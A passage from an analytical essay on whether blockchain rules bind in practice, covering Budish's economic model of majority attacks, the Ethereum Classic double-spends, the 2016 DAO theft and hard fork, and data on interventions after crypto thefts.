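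Legal pressure also has to reach enough of the people who run the software. A court can order a developer to publish new software, but thousands of miners or validators in other countries may decline to install it. Governments have still used court orders and sanctions against operators, and these work best where a few companies in one country do most of the mining or validating.

### One employee or many independent parties

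The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta has asked why anyone needs a blockchain if trusted people end up making its rules anyway. One answer is that it matters how many people have to agree to a change. An agreement that one employee can undo with a password is very different from one that several heads of state would have to undo together.

Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of agreeing, at some point in the year, to break a particular rule. If any single named operator can do it alone, the chance that the rule fails is 1 in 20. If it takes seven out of ten operators, and each makes up their mind independently, the chance is the sum of the probabilities that exactly seven, eight, nine or ten of them agree:

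Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 10, which is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁸

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten operators. The rule now has about 1 chance in 12 million of failing, although each operator is as easy to persuade as before.

Nearly all of this protection depends on the operators being independent. If all ten follow the advice of one developer, or answer to one court, whoever persuades that developer or judge has persuaded all ten, and the risk rises back towards 1 in 20. A large theft can have the same effect, because it gives everyone a reason to break the rule on the same day. Before relying on Ana's lock, her investors would need to know how many validators the chain has, who pays them, whose software they install and which courts have jurisdiction over them.

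## The view that code binds up to a price

Some economists judge blockchains as Szabo judged vending machines, by comparing what an attacker could gain with the cost of breaking in. They treat security as an amount of money, so a rule holds only against those who would gain less than that amount by breaking it.

The economist Eric Budish calculated the amount for Bitcoin and similar chains in *Trust at Scale* (2024), later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2025). He starts from a theft called a double-spend. Suppose Carl sends bitcoin to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrencies, and sells it there for dollars. Meanwhile, he secretly builds a rival branch of the blockchain in which he sent the same coins to another account of his own. Once the exchange has paid out the dollars, he publishes his branch. If he controls most of the computing power, his branch will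 contain more work than the public one, so nodes will switch to it, leaving Carl with both the dollars and the bitcoin.

### Three equations

Anyone with suitable machines may mine bitcoin. New miners join while mining pays more than it costs, and some leave when it pays less, so in the long run total costs equal total pay:

N × c = p

Here N is the amount of computing power that honest miners run, c is the cost of running one unit of it for the roughly ten minutes it takes to produce a block, and p is the payment for a block, in new coins and users' fees. Budish puts p at about $250,000 in recent years, or $36 million per day.

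To overtake the honest miners, Carl needs more computing power than they have. Call his power A × N, where A is greater than 1, and suppose the attack lasts as long as t blocks normally take. If V is what he would gain, the attack doesn't pay as long as

A × N × c × t > V

Since N × c equals p, the two conditions combine into a third:

p > V / (A × t)

The payment for each block must therefore be large compared with the value of an attack. The argument also applies to proof of stake, where c is the return validators give up by locking up their coins.

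The cost of the attack depends on A and t. With barely more than half of all computing power, Carl would need a very long time to get ahead, and with far more than half he would pay for machines he didn't need. In Budish's main example, Carl spreads his payments over an hour and the exchange waits another hour before releasing the dollars. His cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power (A), or 59% of the new total, and lasts 14 blocks on average (t). A × t is then 20, so the attack costs 20 × $250,000, or $5 million.

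Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, though not by double-spending. At $36 million per day, the network would take 175 days to pay miners that much, while Carl's attack would take less than three hours. To make a double-spend of that size unprofitable, the network would have to pay miners $315 million per block, 1,260 times the amount in Budish's figures.

Since April 2024, miners have received 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or 450 per day, plus fees. At $80,000 per bitcoin, the new coins are worth $36 million per day, and at $40,000 they are worth $18 million. The number of new coins halves roughly every four years, and the cost of an attack halves with it unless a higher price or higher fees make up the difference.

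This kind of security is expensive because the network has to pay for it every ten minutes, whether or not anyone is planning an attack, and the payment has to rise in proportion to what an attacker could gain. In the main example, protection against a $1 billion attack would cost $2.6 trillion per year, and protection against a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the world produced in 2023. A bank, by contrast, can hire a few guards and rely on police and courts for the rest, and those also protect many other banks. The United States spends about $300 billion per year on its police, courts and prisons.

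Even $5 million may overstate what the attack costs Carl. Once everyone accepts his branch, he collects the payment for each block in it. If his machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the puzzle gets no harder, and bitcoin keeps its price, then he spends A × t × N × c and earns A × t × p. By the first equation these amounts are equal, so the attack costs him nothing overall. Budish thinks those conditions are unrealistic, but they show how little the running costs alone might deter Carl.

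### When attackers lose their equipment

So far Carl has rented his machines for a few hours and handed them back. In practice Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else. If Carl had to buy such chips and the attack made them worthless, he would lose their full price. The condition for security becomes

N × C > V

where C is the price of one unit of equipment. Budish assumes that equipment accounts for 40% of mining costs, which is $100,000 per block. He also assumes that its owners need a return of 50% per year, or about 0.0008% per block, because chips go out of date quickly and mining is risky. Dividing $100,000 by 0.0008% gives $12.5 billion for all the equipment. That is 2,500 times the $5 million that Carl would have paid to rent it, and enough to make a $6.3 billion theft a bad investment.

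But something has to make the equipment worthless, such as a collapse in bitcoin's price after the attack destroys confidence in it. Everyone else who owns bitcoin would then lose money too, and someone who had bet on a fall in the price could attack for that reason alone. In April 2024 traders had about $24 billion of bitcoin futures open on the main cryptocurrency exchanges, which gives an idea of how much such a bet could pay.

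Users could also respond with a hard fork that changes the puzzle, so that neither Carl's chips nor honest miners' chips work any longer. Budish quotes Buterin's warning from 2016 that this defence is available only once, after which the attacker "can attack again and again". A court could fine or imprison Carl, but then the law would be protecting the blockchain, which was supposed to work without it.

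### Punishing only the attackers

Proof of stake offers a more precise penalty, because validators' deposits are entries on the chain and its software can destroy them. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) proved when a protocol can penalize only attackers. Such a protocol must ensure that attackers lose part of their investment after an attack that leads honest nodes to confirm conflicting histories, and that honest participants can always recover all of theirs.

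| What the protocol can rely on | Share with which attackers can create conflicting histories | Can it punish only them? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive promptly, but honest participants may go offline at any time | One half | No |
| Honest validators stay online, but messages may take an unknown length of time | One third | No |
| Honest validators stay online, and every message arrives within a known time | One third | Yes, if they hold less than two thirds |

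Bitcoin has to work even when miners come and go, so no version of it can meet both requirements. Suppose two equally powerful groups each build a branch without hearing from the other. One group is honest, and the other deliberately keeps its branch secret. A node that comes online later receives two equally good branches and has no way to determine which group cheated. Any rule that punished the cheats would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

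Unknown delays cause a different problem. Three groups might each hold a third of the stake. Two are honest but cannot reach each other, and the third tells each of them that it has heard nothing from the other. Each honest group has enough stake to confirm payments when combined with the dishonest group's, so the two honest groups confirm conflicting histories. By the time they find out, the dishonest group may have sold its stake.

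If messages arrive within a known time, the attackers' signatures identify them. Confirming a block requires signatures from validators holding two thirds of the stake. Two conflicting blocks need four thirds between them, so validators holding at least one third must have signed both, which an honest validator never does. The protocol locks deposits for longer than this evidence takes to spread, then destroys those of the validators who signed both blocks. An attacker with 60% of the stake would lose more than half of it.

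The guarantee ends when attackers hold two thirds of the stake. They can then withdraw their deposits before anyone confirms the penalty. In Budish's words, they control "the protocol's legal system". He reports that the defenses Ethereum's documentation describes for that case are the huge cost of acquiring so much stake and people agreeing among themselves to move to another fork.

Stopping a chain is much cheaper than rewriting it. Anyone with more than a third of the stake can prevent Ethereum from finalizing payments by staying silent. A network failure could also silence validators, so the protocol takes silent validators' deposits only slowly. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum would cost 0.09% of the total honest stake for a day and 4.68% for a week.

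### The attacks on Ethereum Classic

Ethereum Classic is a good test of this view because its founders had declared that nobody should ever reverse a transaction. Outsiders rewrote its transaction history four times in two years.

| Attack | Blocks replaced | Coins double-spent | Value of coins double-spent | Value of all the chain's coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2019 | About 140 | 219,500 | $1.1 million | $560 million |
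| 31 July to 1 August 2020 | More than 3,500 | 807,260 | $5.6 million | $860 million |
| 6 August 2020 | 4,236 | About 238,000 | $1.68 million | $840 million |
| 29 August 2020 | More than 7,000 | Unknown | Unknown | $760 million |

The exchange Coinbase detected the 2019 attack, and The Hacker News (2019) reported the number of coins. The market values come from Budish. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs the largest known theft, because the company had by chance kept a copy of the discarded branch:

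1. Between 29 and 31 July 2020 the attacker withdrew about 807,000 coins from an exchange, probably OKEx.
2. At 16:36 UTC on 31 July the attacker began to mine in secret, with computing power rented at double the usual price. The bill came to about 17.5 bitcoins, then worth $192,000.
3. Within about an hour, the attacker's hidden blocks contained payments of all the coins to other wallets under the attacker's control.
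4. Over the next nine hours the attacker sent the same coins back to the exchange on the public chain, in small amounts. The exchange credited them, which gave the attacker time to sell the balance and withdraw the proceeds.
5. At 04:53 UTC on 1 August the attacker published the hidden blocks. They contained more work than the public chain, so the deposits to the exchange disappeared.

Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* estimates the rental bill from a price chart, assuming the attacker rented all the computing power on offer, and converts it to $170,000 instead of $192,000. On either figure, the theft brought in about 30 times the bill. The attacker also earned 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth around $90,000, which covered about half of the bill. At the usual rental price, the rewards would have covered nearly all of it, much as Budish's model predicts.

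Bystanders also suffered losses. Some payments that other people made during those 12 hours vanished, and honest miners lost their rewards. One type of node software rejected the new branch, so some miners kept extending the old one for part of the next day.

Five days after the first August theft came to light, the same attacker struck again with coins left over from that theft. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* traces the losses to the exchange Bitfinex and one unidentified service. At the end of the month, The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) put the cost of renting enough computing power for an attack at $4,860 per hour. At the chain's typical speed of 275 blocks per hour, replacing 7,000 blocks would take about a day and cost about $120,000. Ethereum Classic advised exchanges to wait for well over 7,000 blocks before accepting a payment,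 according to ForkLog.

The chain was cheap to attack because it had only about 3% of Ethereum's computing power, and the same machines could mine on either chain. The attacker could rent them and so had no equipment of their own to lose. The price did not collapse either. The total value of the chain's coins was only 2% lower just before the second August attack than just before the first, and 12% lower by the third, though nobody knows what it would have been without the attacks. Budish and colleagues also say that, in general, there is only weak evidence that double-spends crash a currency's price.

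Ethereum Classic's supporters kept their promise not to rewrite the ledger, but it covered only their own conduct, and the attackers had never made it. The nodes that switched to the attackers' branch followed the rules exactly. *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* (2019), a note on the 2019 attack by the law firm Perkins Coie, called the idea of an unchangeable ledger "a potentially costly oversimplification".

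The attackers could cancel their own payments and leave out other people's, but they couldn't spend coins without the owner's key or change what a smart contract does. Ana's lock would have survived all four attacks, unless she had created it during the hours of transactions that were erased.

### A majority that already exists

Budish's equations mainly concern an outsider who has to acquire a majority. Applying them to a group that already has one requires an inference beyond his results. Such a group doesn't need to rent machines or buy stake, so its only deterrents are those the seven companies weighed earlier: the difficulty of coordinating, lost confidence and punishment.

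Budish's figures give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a group of Bitcoin miners owns half of the $12.5 billion of equipment and double-spends $6.3 billion. If bitcoin's price then falls by a fraction d, their gain, which they hold in bitcoin, shrinks to $6.3 billion × (1 − d). Their machines lose value faster than the currency, because electricity costs as much as before and the whole loss comes out of the 40% of income that pays for equipment. A 10% fall in the price therefore cuts the machines' value by a quarter. The table compares these miners with an outsider who has to buy $12.5 billion of machines and can resell them afterwards for what they are then worth.

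| Fall in bitcoin's price | Outsider's result | Existing miners' result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.3 billion profit | $6.3 billion profit |
| 10% | $2.5 billion profit | $4.1 billion profit |
| 20% | $1.2 billion loss | $1.9 billion profit |
| 30% | $5.0 billion loss | $0.3 billion loss |

The outsider breaks even if the price falls by about 17%, and the existing miners if it falls by about 29%. The table leaves out the costs of coordination and punishment, which could determine whether either would profit.

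Lost confidence may deter a group less than these totals suggest. Budish and colleagues summarize an argument by Deb and others that a fall in the currency's price hurts every validator, including those who refused to take part, while a bribe goes only to those who accept it. A validator who expects the attack to succeed anyway gains nothing by refusing, so a small bribe may be enough. Destroying the deposits of those who take part would give validators a reason to refuse, provided the group stays below two thirds.

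Someone can also borrow a majority of votes. In April 2022 an attacker briefly borrowed enough tokens to control Beanstalk Farms, a project whose token-holders decided how to use its funds, and used them to vote to transfer $182 million to the attacker's own accounts. Budish includes the case in his list of thefts because borrowing control cost far less than owning it would have.

An override that moves other people's coins needs more than a majority of miners or validators, because exchanges, shops and wallet companies must also accept the new software. A chain that is very expensive for a thief to rewrite could therefore be easy for its own community to change. Automatic penalties could not have stopped Sui's recovery of stolen coins, because holders of far more than two thirds of the stake approved it.

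### Objections to the model

When Budish completed his draft in July 2024, nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, although exchanges held far more than $5 million. The basic calculation therefore seems to leave out something important, which Budish suggests is the threat of losing equipment. That is plausible, but it leaves a range from $5 million to $12.5 billion, and a chain's place in it depends on how users, courts and markets would respond to an attack. So the model is better at explaining why chains that are cheap to attack fail than at predicting when an expensive one will.

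An outsider might also be unable to get the machines at any price. In August 2023, matching Bitcoin's computing power would have taken about 2.3 million of the latest machines, and Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers would have supplied 0.05% of that power. Lovejoy notes in *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold* that the cost of an attack varies widely with how much computing power is available to rent. This objection doesn't apply to existing miners, who already have the machines.

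Exchanges can protect themselves by waiting longer. If the attacker's payments and the waiting period together take a week instead of two hours, the cost of an attack rises from 20 block payments to about 1,100, or $275 million. That is still a small fraction of $6.3 billion, and a week is a long time to wait for a payment. Victims can also rent computing power to rebuild the original branch. Lovejoy found such counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold, a smaller offshoot of Bitcoin. Budish replies that every large user would have to be ready to launch a majority attack immediately.

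Bitcoin's defenders most often told Budish that its community would reject the attacker's branch. He accepts that this could work, but asks whether a bank that had lost billions would want to rely on an informal group of enthusiasts to decide that the longest branch didn't count. Their defense also gives considerable support to the view that operators have the last word, because the community would be protecting past payments by overriding the rule that nodes follow the branch with the most work.

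Finally, a thief seldom needs a majority of the mining power. The largest double-spend with a known value on Budish's list took $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold in May 2018. Several thefts that relied on faulty code or stolen keys, and so required no mining power, took more than $500 million each.

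## Whether a rule survives a large loss: Ethereum and The DAO in 2016

In June 2016, when Ethereum was less than a year old, somebody used a mistake in a smart contract to steal about 4% of all the ether in existence. Less than five weeks later, most of the chain's miners were running software that took it back.

### What The DAO promised

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program instead of managers. People who sent it ether received tokens, initially 100 per ether, which let them vote on which projects to fund. Slock.it, a small company, had led the work on the code and hoped the fund would hire it to develop digital locks. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) reports that an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people put in 11.99 million ether, about 14% of the total supply, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. In *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* (2016), the code's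 main author, Christoph Jentzsch, valued this at roughly $150 million and called it ten times more than anyone could have expected.

Under the terms of sale, the code was binding regardless of what the programmers had meant. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by opponents of the fork, quotes the terms: "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". People who did not understand the code were not supposed to buy tokens.

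Ethereum's website made a broader promise, covering every program on the chain. It said developers could assure their users that a program would keep working even if someone bribed or threatened its author, or if the author saw a profit in tampering with it. So Ethereum's founders had publicly claimed that their rules would hold even when breaking them was profitable.

### How the theft worked

An investor who wanted to leave had to "split" from the fund by creating a copy of it, called a child DAO, and moving their share there. The fault was in the split function. Suppose the attacker owned tokens worth 100 ether.

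1. The attacker's own smart contract asked The DAO to split off its share.
2. The DAO looked up the balance, found 100 ether, and sent 100 ether to the child DAO.
3. Before reducing the balance to zero, it called the attacker's contract to pay out any reward it owed. That call set the attacker's code running, and the code asked for another split.
4. The DAO looked up the balance again. It was still 100, so another 100 ether went to the child DAO.
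5. The loop continued until the attacker's contract stopped asking. Only then did The DAO set the balance to zero.

After 30 rounds, a share of 100 ether had paid out 3,000. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over the money before updating the account.

In late May, Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues had publicly called for a moratorium on The DAO, mainly because of flaws in its voting system. In early June other programmers publicly described the repeated-withdrawal bug. Slock.it prepared a corrected version, but a procedure that protected investors from sudden changes to the code delayed the fix. DuPont reports that nobody could install the new version until token-holders had reviewed it for two weeks and voted for it.

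The attack began on 17 June and took 3,689,577 ether, about 30% of the fund. The next day someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter, which Fortune (2016) quoted. The writer thanked The DAO for a feature that rewarded splitting and said they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether".

### Why there was time to act

The attacker's ether was now in a child DAO, and nobody could take it out until the child's creation period ended. On the day of the theft, Buterin (2016) wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that this was about 27 days away, which meant 14 July. The attacker would then need at least another seven days to replace the child DAO's code, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). That fits the 21 July deadline reporters gave for a fork.

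This delay was an accident of The DAO's design. If the split function had paid ether straight to an ordinary account, the attacker could have sold it within hours, and any rescue would have had to take the ether from its buyers.

The child DAO had the same bug as its parent. A group of volunteers, known as white hats because they broke into the fund to protect it, used the attacker's method to drain the remaining 70% into a child DAO of their own. The code allowed this, so anyone who thought the attacker had a right to the first 30% would have had to grant the volunteers the same right to the rest.

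Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog to which Sirer contributed, estimated that, as of late June, investors could expect to lose between 30% and 100% of their money if nobody changed Ethereum's software. They would lose 30% if the white hats could return everything they had rescued. Some opponents of a fork thought that even this 30% was safe from the attacker, because the white hats could follow the attacker into each new child DAO and split the money again until one side gave up.

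### Why the soft fork failed

Ethereum's developers first tried a soft fork to freeze the money. Miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, which would give people time to decide what to do next. Buterin stressed in capital letters that there would be no rollback.

In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) explained how miners would vote on the freeze. Every Ethereum block has a gas limit, which caps the computation in it, and miners can raise or lower this limit slightly with each block. Supporters would lower it from 4.7 million, and the freeze would begin if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. Miners who did not install the new software would count as voting against.

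On 28 June, two days before the soft fork was expected to start, Hacking Distributed published a flaw in it. Ethereum normally charges for every step of computation, even when a program fails, so flooding the network with heavy programs is expensive. Under the soft fork, it would cost almost nothing. An attacker could send a program that performed a million pointless calculations and then called the thief's child DAO in its last line. A miner would have to run the whole program to discover the call and would then have to throw the transaction away. The miner could not keep the fee, because nodes with ordinary software would reject a block that charged for a transaction but left out its effects. The attacker could also get these programs to the front of the queue by offering a very high fee that nobody would ever collect.

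Searching the program's text for the forbidden address would not have solved the problem, because a programmer can disguise an address. In general, the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it.

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that employed many of the developers, issued a warning the same day. The warning, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), advised the community to vote against the soft fork until someone found a better solution, and noted that no money could leave before 14 July anyway. The developers dropped the soft fork.

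A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) extended the argument to any attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on what they do when they run. Blocking particular senders is easier because every transaction shows who sent it, but that would not have been enough here, since anyone could write a program that called the child DAO. This supports the view that good design can make an override difficult. In this case, though, it protected only against the milder remedy, a freeze that would have left every balance unchanged. The remaining remedy was to rewrite some of those balances.

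### What the hard fork did

The developers listed 116 accounts: The DAO, its child DAOs and their reserve accounts. At block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, the new software moved all the ether in those accounts to a refund contract, without a signature from any of their owners. Detrio reproduces the contract's code, which is about 20 lines long. Investors received 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens they handed in. A second function sent the leftover ether to a trustee, who dealt with unusual cases.

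Investors did not wait. CoinDesk counted 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, which emptied the contract of 43% of its ether.

Miners discarded no blocks in the fork, and all payments made since 17 June stood, although DuPont describes the fork as "rolling back" the ledger and many other accounts use similar words. The theft is still on record. A computer that checks Ethereum's history from the beginning today will replay the attack in full and then, at block 1,920,000, carry out the transfer that cancelled its result. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, part of the current technical specification, still contains the instruction for that transfer.

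Ethereum Classic's supporters agree that the fork was not a rollback, but they think it was worse. A rollback undoes everyone's transactions alike, whereas in the fork people picked out one program and replaced its results with ones they preferred. For bystanders, though, a rollback would have been worse, because returning to 17 June would have erased a month of their payments.

### Who agreed to it

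Jeffrey Wilcke, who led the work on Geth, Ethereum's most widely used node software, wrote in *To fork or not to fork* on 15 July that "no decision is the right one" (Wilcke, 2016). He said that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. The website Carbonvote would give people one vote for each ether they held, and the result would determine whether Geth followed the fork by default.

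About 87% of the votes were in favour, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. But only 6% of all ether took part, so the coins that voted for the fork made up about 5% of the supply. Ethereum Classic's history adds that the vote opened and closed within 12 hours, while half the world was asleep, and that a single address supplied a quarter of the votes. That address did not decide the result, because even if it voted in favour, about 83% of the other votes were also in favour. The low turnout is a more serious weakness, because people with money in The DAO had the most reason to follow the news closely.

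Coin-weighted votes are also easy to buy. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presented a working program that paid people for their votes on Carbonvote. This is not evidence that anyone bought votes in 2016.

Miners appeared to support the fork more strongly, but their choices reflected what they expected each other to do as well as what they wanted. On the day of the fork, Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners had moved to the new chain. A miner earns nothing from blocks that everyone else abandons, so each had a reason to join whichever side the others seemed likely to choose. Ethpool, a group of miners who shared their income, held a poll in which 65% of the computing power that voted opposed the fork. The pool supported the fork anyway because the other large pools had already done so and it did not want to risk its members' income.

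Geth's default setting added to this pressure. People who updated the program without thinking joined the fork, and those who objected had to start it with the option "--oppose-dao-fork". In the soft fork three weeks earlier, miners who did nothing had counted as opponents. Mist, a program for ordinary users, did ask them to choose, but miners and exchanges mostly ran Geth.

Even together, these measures are weak evidence that most users wanted the fork, but they are good evidence that few people with influence were prepared to resist it. The people with influence, who decided the outcome in practice, were the developers who wrote the software and set its defaults, the managers of the mining pools, and the exchanges that chose which coin to call ether.

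Many of them also had something to lose. *Stick a fork in it*, by Kiffer, Levin and Mislove, reports that The DAO's investors included a number of Ethereum's developers. About a dozen well-known people, including Buterin, had served as the fund's "curators", who could veto certain actions, and their names had reassured buyers. This doesn't prove that they acted from self-interest, since they may also have believed that the theft threatened Ethereum itself. But some of the people behind the override were also victims, which made agreement much easier to reach than if strangers had suffered the loss.

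### The argument at the time

Supporters of the fork said that someone had stolen the money and the community could return it. Hacking Distributed noted that the investors were among the technology's earliest and most optimistic users, and that a large loss would seriously harm smart contracts in general. It declined to take a side on the principle but called a hard fork the cleanest and most secure option technically.

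Some supporters also worried that a thief with so much ether could disrupt the chain after Ethereum's planned move to proof of stake. Ethereum Classic's history calls this fear a myth and says that the designers of the new system rejected it. The risk depends on how much ether other people stake. If the thief staked 4% of all ether and everyone else together staked less than 8%, the thief would have more than a third of the staked ether, enough to stop payments from becoming final.

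Opponents called the fork a bailout. Only The DAO's investors would get money back, but the people who owned the roughly 86% of ether outside the fund would share the risk of a split and the damage to Ethereum's reputation. DuPont studied hundreds of Reddit comments and found users who insisted that "Ethereum worked exactly as intended". One of their critics replied that "we don't live in this idealistic cryptoanarchy world yet".

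DuPont thinks people with legal training would find the attacker's letter almost comical, because courts consider intent and a website's terms cannot replace the law. This answers the attacker well, but it doesn't answer opponents of the fork who, like Arvicco, accepted that courts could pursue a thief.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the fork would achieve. If the white hats' rescue held, the fork would save investors from a loss of about 30%, or 3.6 million ether. If the white hats could also have held the attacker in a permanent stalemate, the fork would have gained investors only the ether stuck in it. Ethereum Classic's supporters conclude that the fork was unnecessary. They may be right, but volunteers would have had to keep blocking the attacker for months or years, and nobody tested whether they would.

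### What happened to the old chain

Kiffer and colleagues found that the old chain, now Ethereum Classic, lost about 90% of its nodes at once. Proof-of-work puzzles get easier when blocks arrive too slowly, but only by a limited amount per block, so the remaining miners faced puzzles meant for ten times as many. The average gap between blocks rose from 14 seconds to more than 20 minutes, and the chain took two days to recover. Over the next two weeks, its puzzles became harder while Ethereum's became easier, which suggests that some miners had returned to the old chain.

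The exchange Poloniex began trading the old chain's coins three days after the fork, and within about another week they were worth up to 0.4 ether each. On 26 July, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would concentrate on the new chain but had never opposed other chains that used its code. The table shows what each group ended up with on the two chains.

| | On Ethereum | On Ethereum Classic |
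|---|---|---|
| Investors in The DAO | A refund of 1 ether per 100 tokens | Most of the 70% that the white hats had rescued, after a delay |
| The attacker | Nothing | About 3.5 million coins |
| Other owners of ether | The same balance as before | The same number of coins |

The attacker received those coins because the white hats did not maintain the stalemate on the old chain. The fork therefore recovered the stolen ether only for people who accepted the fork, and the theft succeeded on the old chain, which kept the original rules.

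The split also created a new way to lose money. A payment signed for one chain was usually valid on the other, so a stranger could copy it across and move coins the owner meant to keep. Buterin mentioned these "replay attacks" on the day of the fork, though he told people with no interest in the old chain that they need not worry. Ethereum Classic's history nevertheless claims that the fork's supporters gave no warning because preparing for a split would have made one more likely.

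The fork disproves the strongest version of the claim on Ethereum's website, because people stopped an "unstoppable" program about a year after the chain began. Ana's lock, which the investors relied on, therefore also depends on how many people would sympathise with someone who wanted it opened.

One case cannot show how likely such an override is. The thief took about 4% of all ether, the money sat in known accounts for a month, the chain was young, and influential people were among the victims. Any of these might have been decisive. Ethereum's users have not reversed a theft in this way since, though some later thefts were larger. The case also doesn't show that the people who run a chain would take strangers' money for themselves, because this override returned the money to the people who had put it in.

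Sirer, who celebrated the fork with Buterin over a bottle of champagne, described it in April 2026 as "chaotic, painful, and deeply divisive". He credits the episode with making security audits standard practice and thinks it is time to build another DAO. He also writes that technology cares only about code and not about social consensus, which is hard to reconcile with a fork in which consensus changed what the code had done. By April 2026 Ethereum Classic was worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum, so breaking the promise had not left the majority with a less valuable currency than the minority that kept it.

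Others see that consensus as the main legacy of 2016. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the crisis with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro told The Block that other chains had either not faced a similar test or had been divided by it. Ethereum itself split into two chains, although nearly all of its developers and most of its users ended up on the same one.

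## How often blockchains have overridden their own rules

The DAO fork was one response to one theft. Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts, frauds and collapses between 2016 and 2026, with total losses of $78.8 billion. An override could not have saved most of that money. Ten collapses, including those of Terra and the exchange FTX, account for $61.8 billion, and 94 other cases, such as founders running off with investors' money, account for $7.4 billion. The remaining 601 cases were technical attacks, with losses of $9.60 billion, in which somebody could in theory have intervened. Somebody did intervene in 130 of these attacks, which had losses of $7.51 billion.

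People intervened in about one attack in five, but those attacks involved 78% of the money. In a forum post about the data, *Legitimate Overrides*, Elem used a slightly longer list of 137 interventions and put the share of money that anyone tried to protect at 80.6%, but the share recovered at only 26.5%. After thieves took $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022, nobody noticed for six days, so freezing some of their addresses achieved little.

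Many of the 130 interventions also did not involve a blockchain overriding its own rules. The most common kind was pausing a single application, which its own team often did using a power the program already gave them. Elem and Talmon name only about ten chains whose own operators halted the chain, froze accounts or moved balances.

### Larger thefts and more overrides

If code stops binding people once enough money is at stake, overrides should be more common after large thefts, and at first sight they are. The 130 attacks that prompted an intervention cost about $58 million each on average. The other 471 averaged about $4.4 million, or $2.09 billion in total.

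A few very large thefts raise the average for the 130 attacks with an intervention. Fewer than 50 attacks account for about 80% of the losses in the 601 cases. If the 130 include the thefts from Ronin, BNB Chain and Poly Network, which total $1.8 billion, leaving those three out lowers the average to about $45 million. That is still ten times the figure for attacks without an intervention.

But size may not be the cause. An application with large deposits offers more to steal, and it can afford staff to watch for attacks and a way to pause its program. An attack that lasts for hours gives the thief time to take more and everyone else time to respond. Large thefts also attract investigators, while a small team that stops a $50,000 theft may never publish a report. Separating these explanations would require comparing large and small thefts from applications with similar staff and emergency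 powers, which Elem and Talmon did not do.

They also fitted the losses to a power law, a curve on which huge losses are rare but not negligible, and took a very low p-value as confirmation. In the test they used, a low p-value normally means the data don't fit the curve. The losses are clearly concentrated in a few attacks, but they may not follow a power law.

### Key holders, committees and votes

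For 52 of the interventions, Elem and Talmon checked the timing, the outcome and who made the decision.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $550 million |
| A delegated body, such as an emergency committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $880 million |
| A vote or other community-wide decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $170 million |

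The success score seems to be roughly the share of the money that people contained. Sui, for example, scores 73%, and its validators froze $162 million of the $223 million stolen there.

The bottom row, which makes voting look like the best method, rests on only five cases: Ethereum's fork of 2016, Sui, Gnosis Chain, a blocklist on VeChain, and an emergency change at the lending project MakerDAO. MakerDAO's voters changed its risk settings in March 2023 because USDC had slipped below a dollar, not because of a theft.

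Which cases went into the group also depended partly on their outcome. Elem and Talmon counted Sui and Gnosis Chain as votes because a collective decision recovered the money, although validators had frozen it earlier. If Sui's validators had voted no, the case would presumably have counted as a freeze by a delegated body. Adding one failed vote that recovered nothing would cut the average from 87.8% to 73%.

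In the three thefts that led to a vote or fork over recovery, the money was already stuck. A delay in The DAO's program held it on Ethereum, and validators held it on Sui and Gnosis Chain. A vote that takes days would have been too slow to stop a thief who was still emptying accounts. Elem and Talmon accept this, and say the group's high score measures recovery more than stopping an attack.

They also compared narrow interventions, which affect particular accounts or one feature of an application, with broad ones, which affect a whole application or chain. The narrow ones succeeded slightly more often on average (43.5% against 40.4%) and were faster, with a median of 90 minutes against 114. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that stopping a theft requires an intervention that affects every user.

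### Sui: a freeze, then a vote

On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited faulty arithmetic in Cetus, the largest exchange application on the Sui blockchain, and took about $223 million. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that about $61 million of it reached Ethereum through a bridge, a service that takes an asset on one chain and pays out its equivalent on another. The other $162 million was still on Sui when validators acted.

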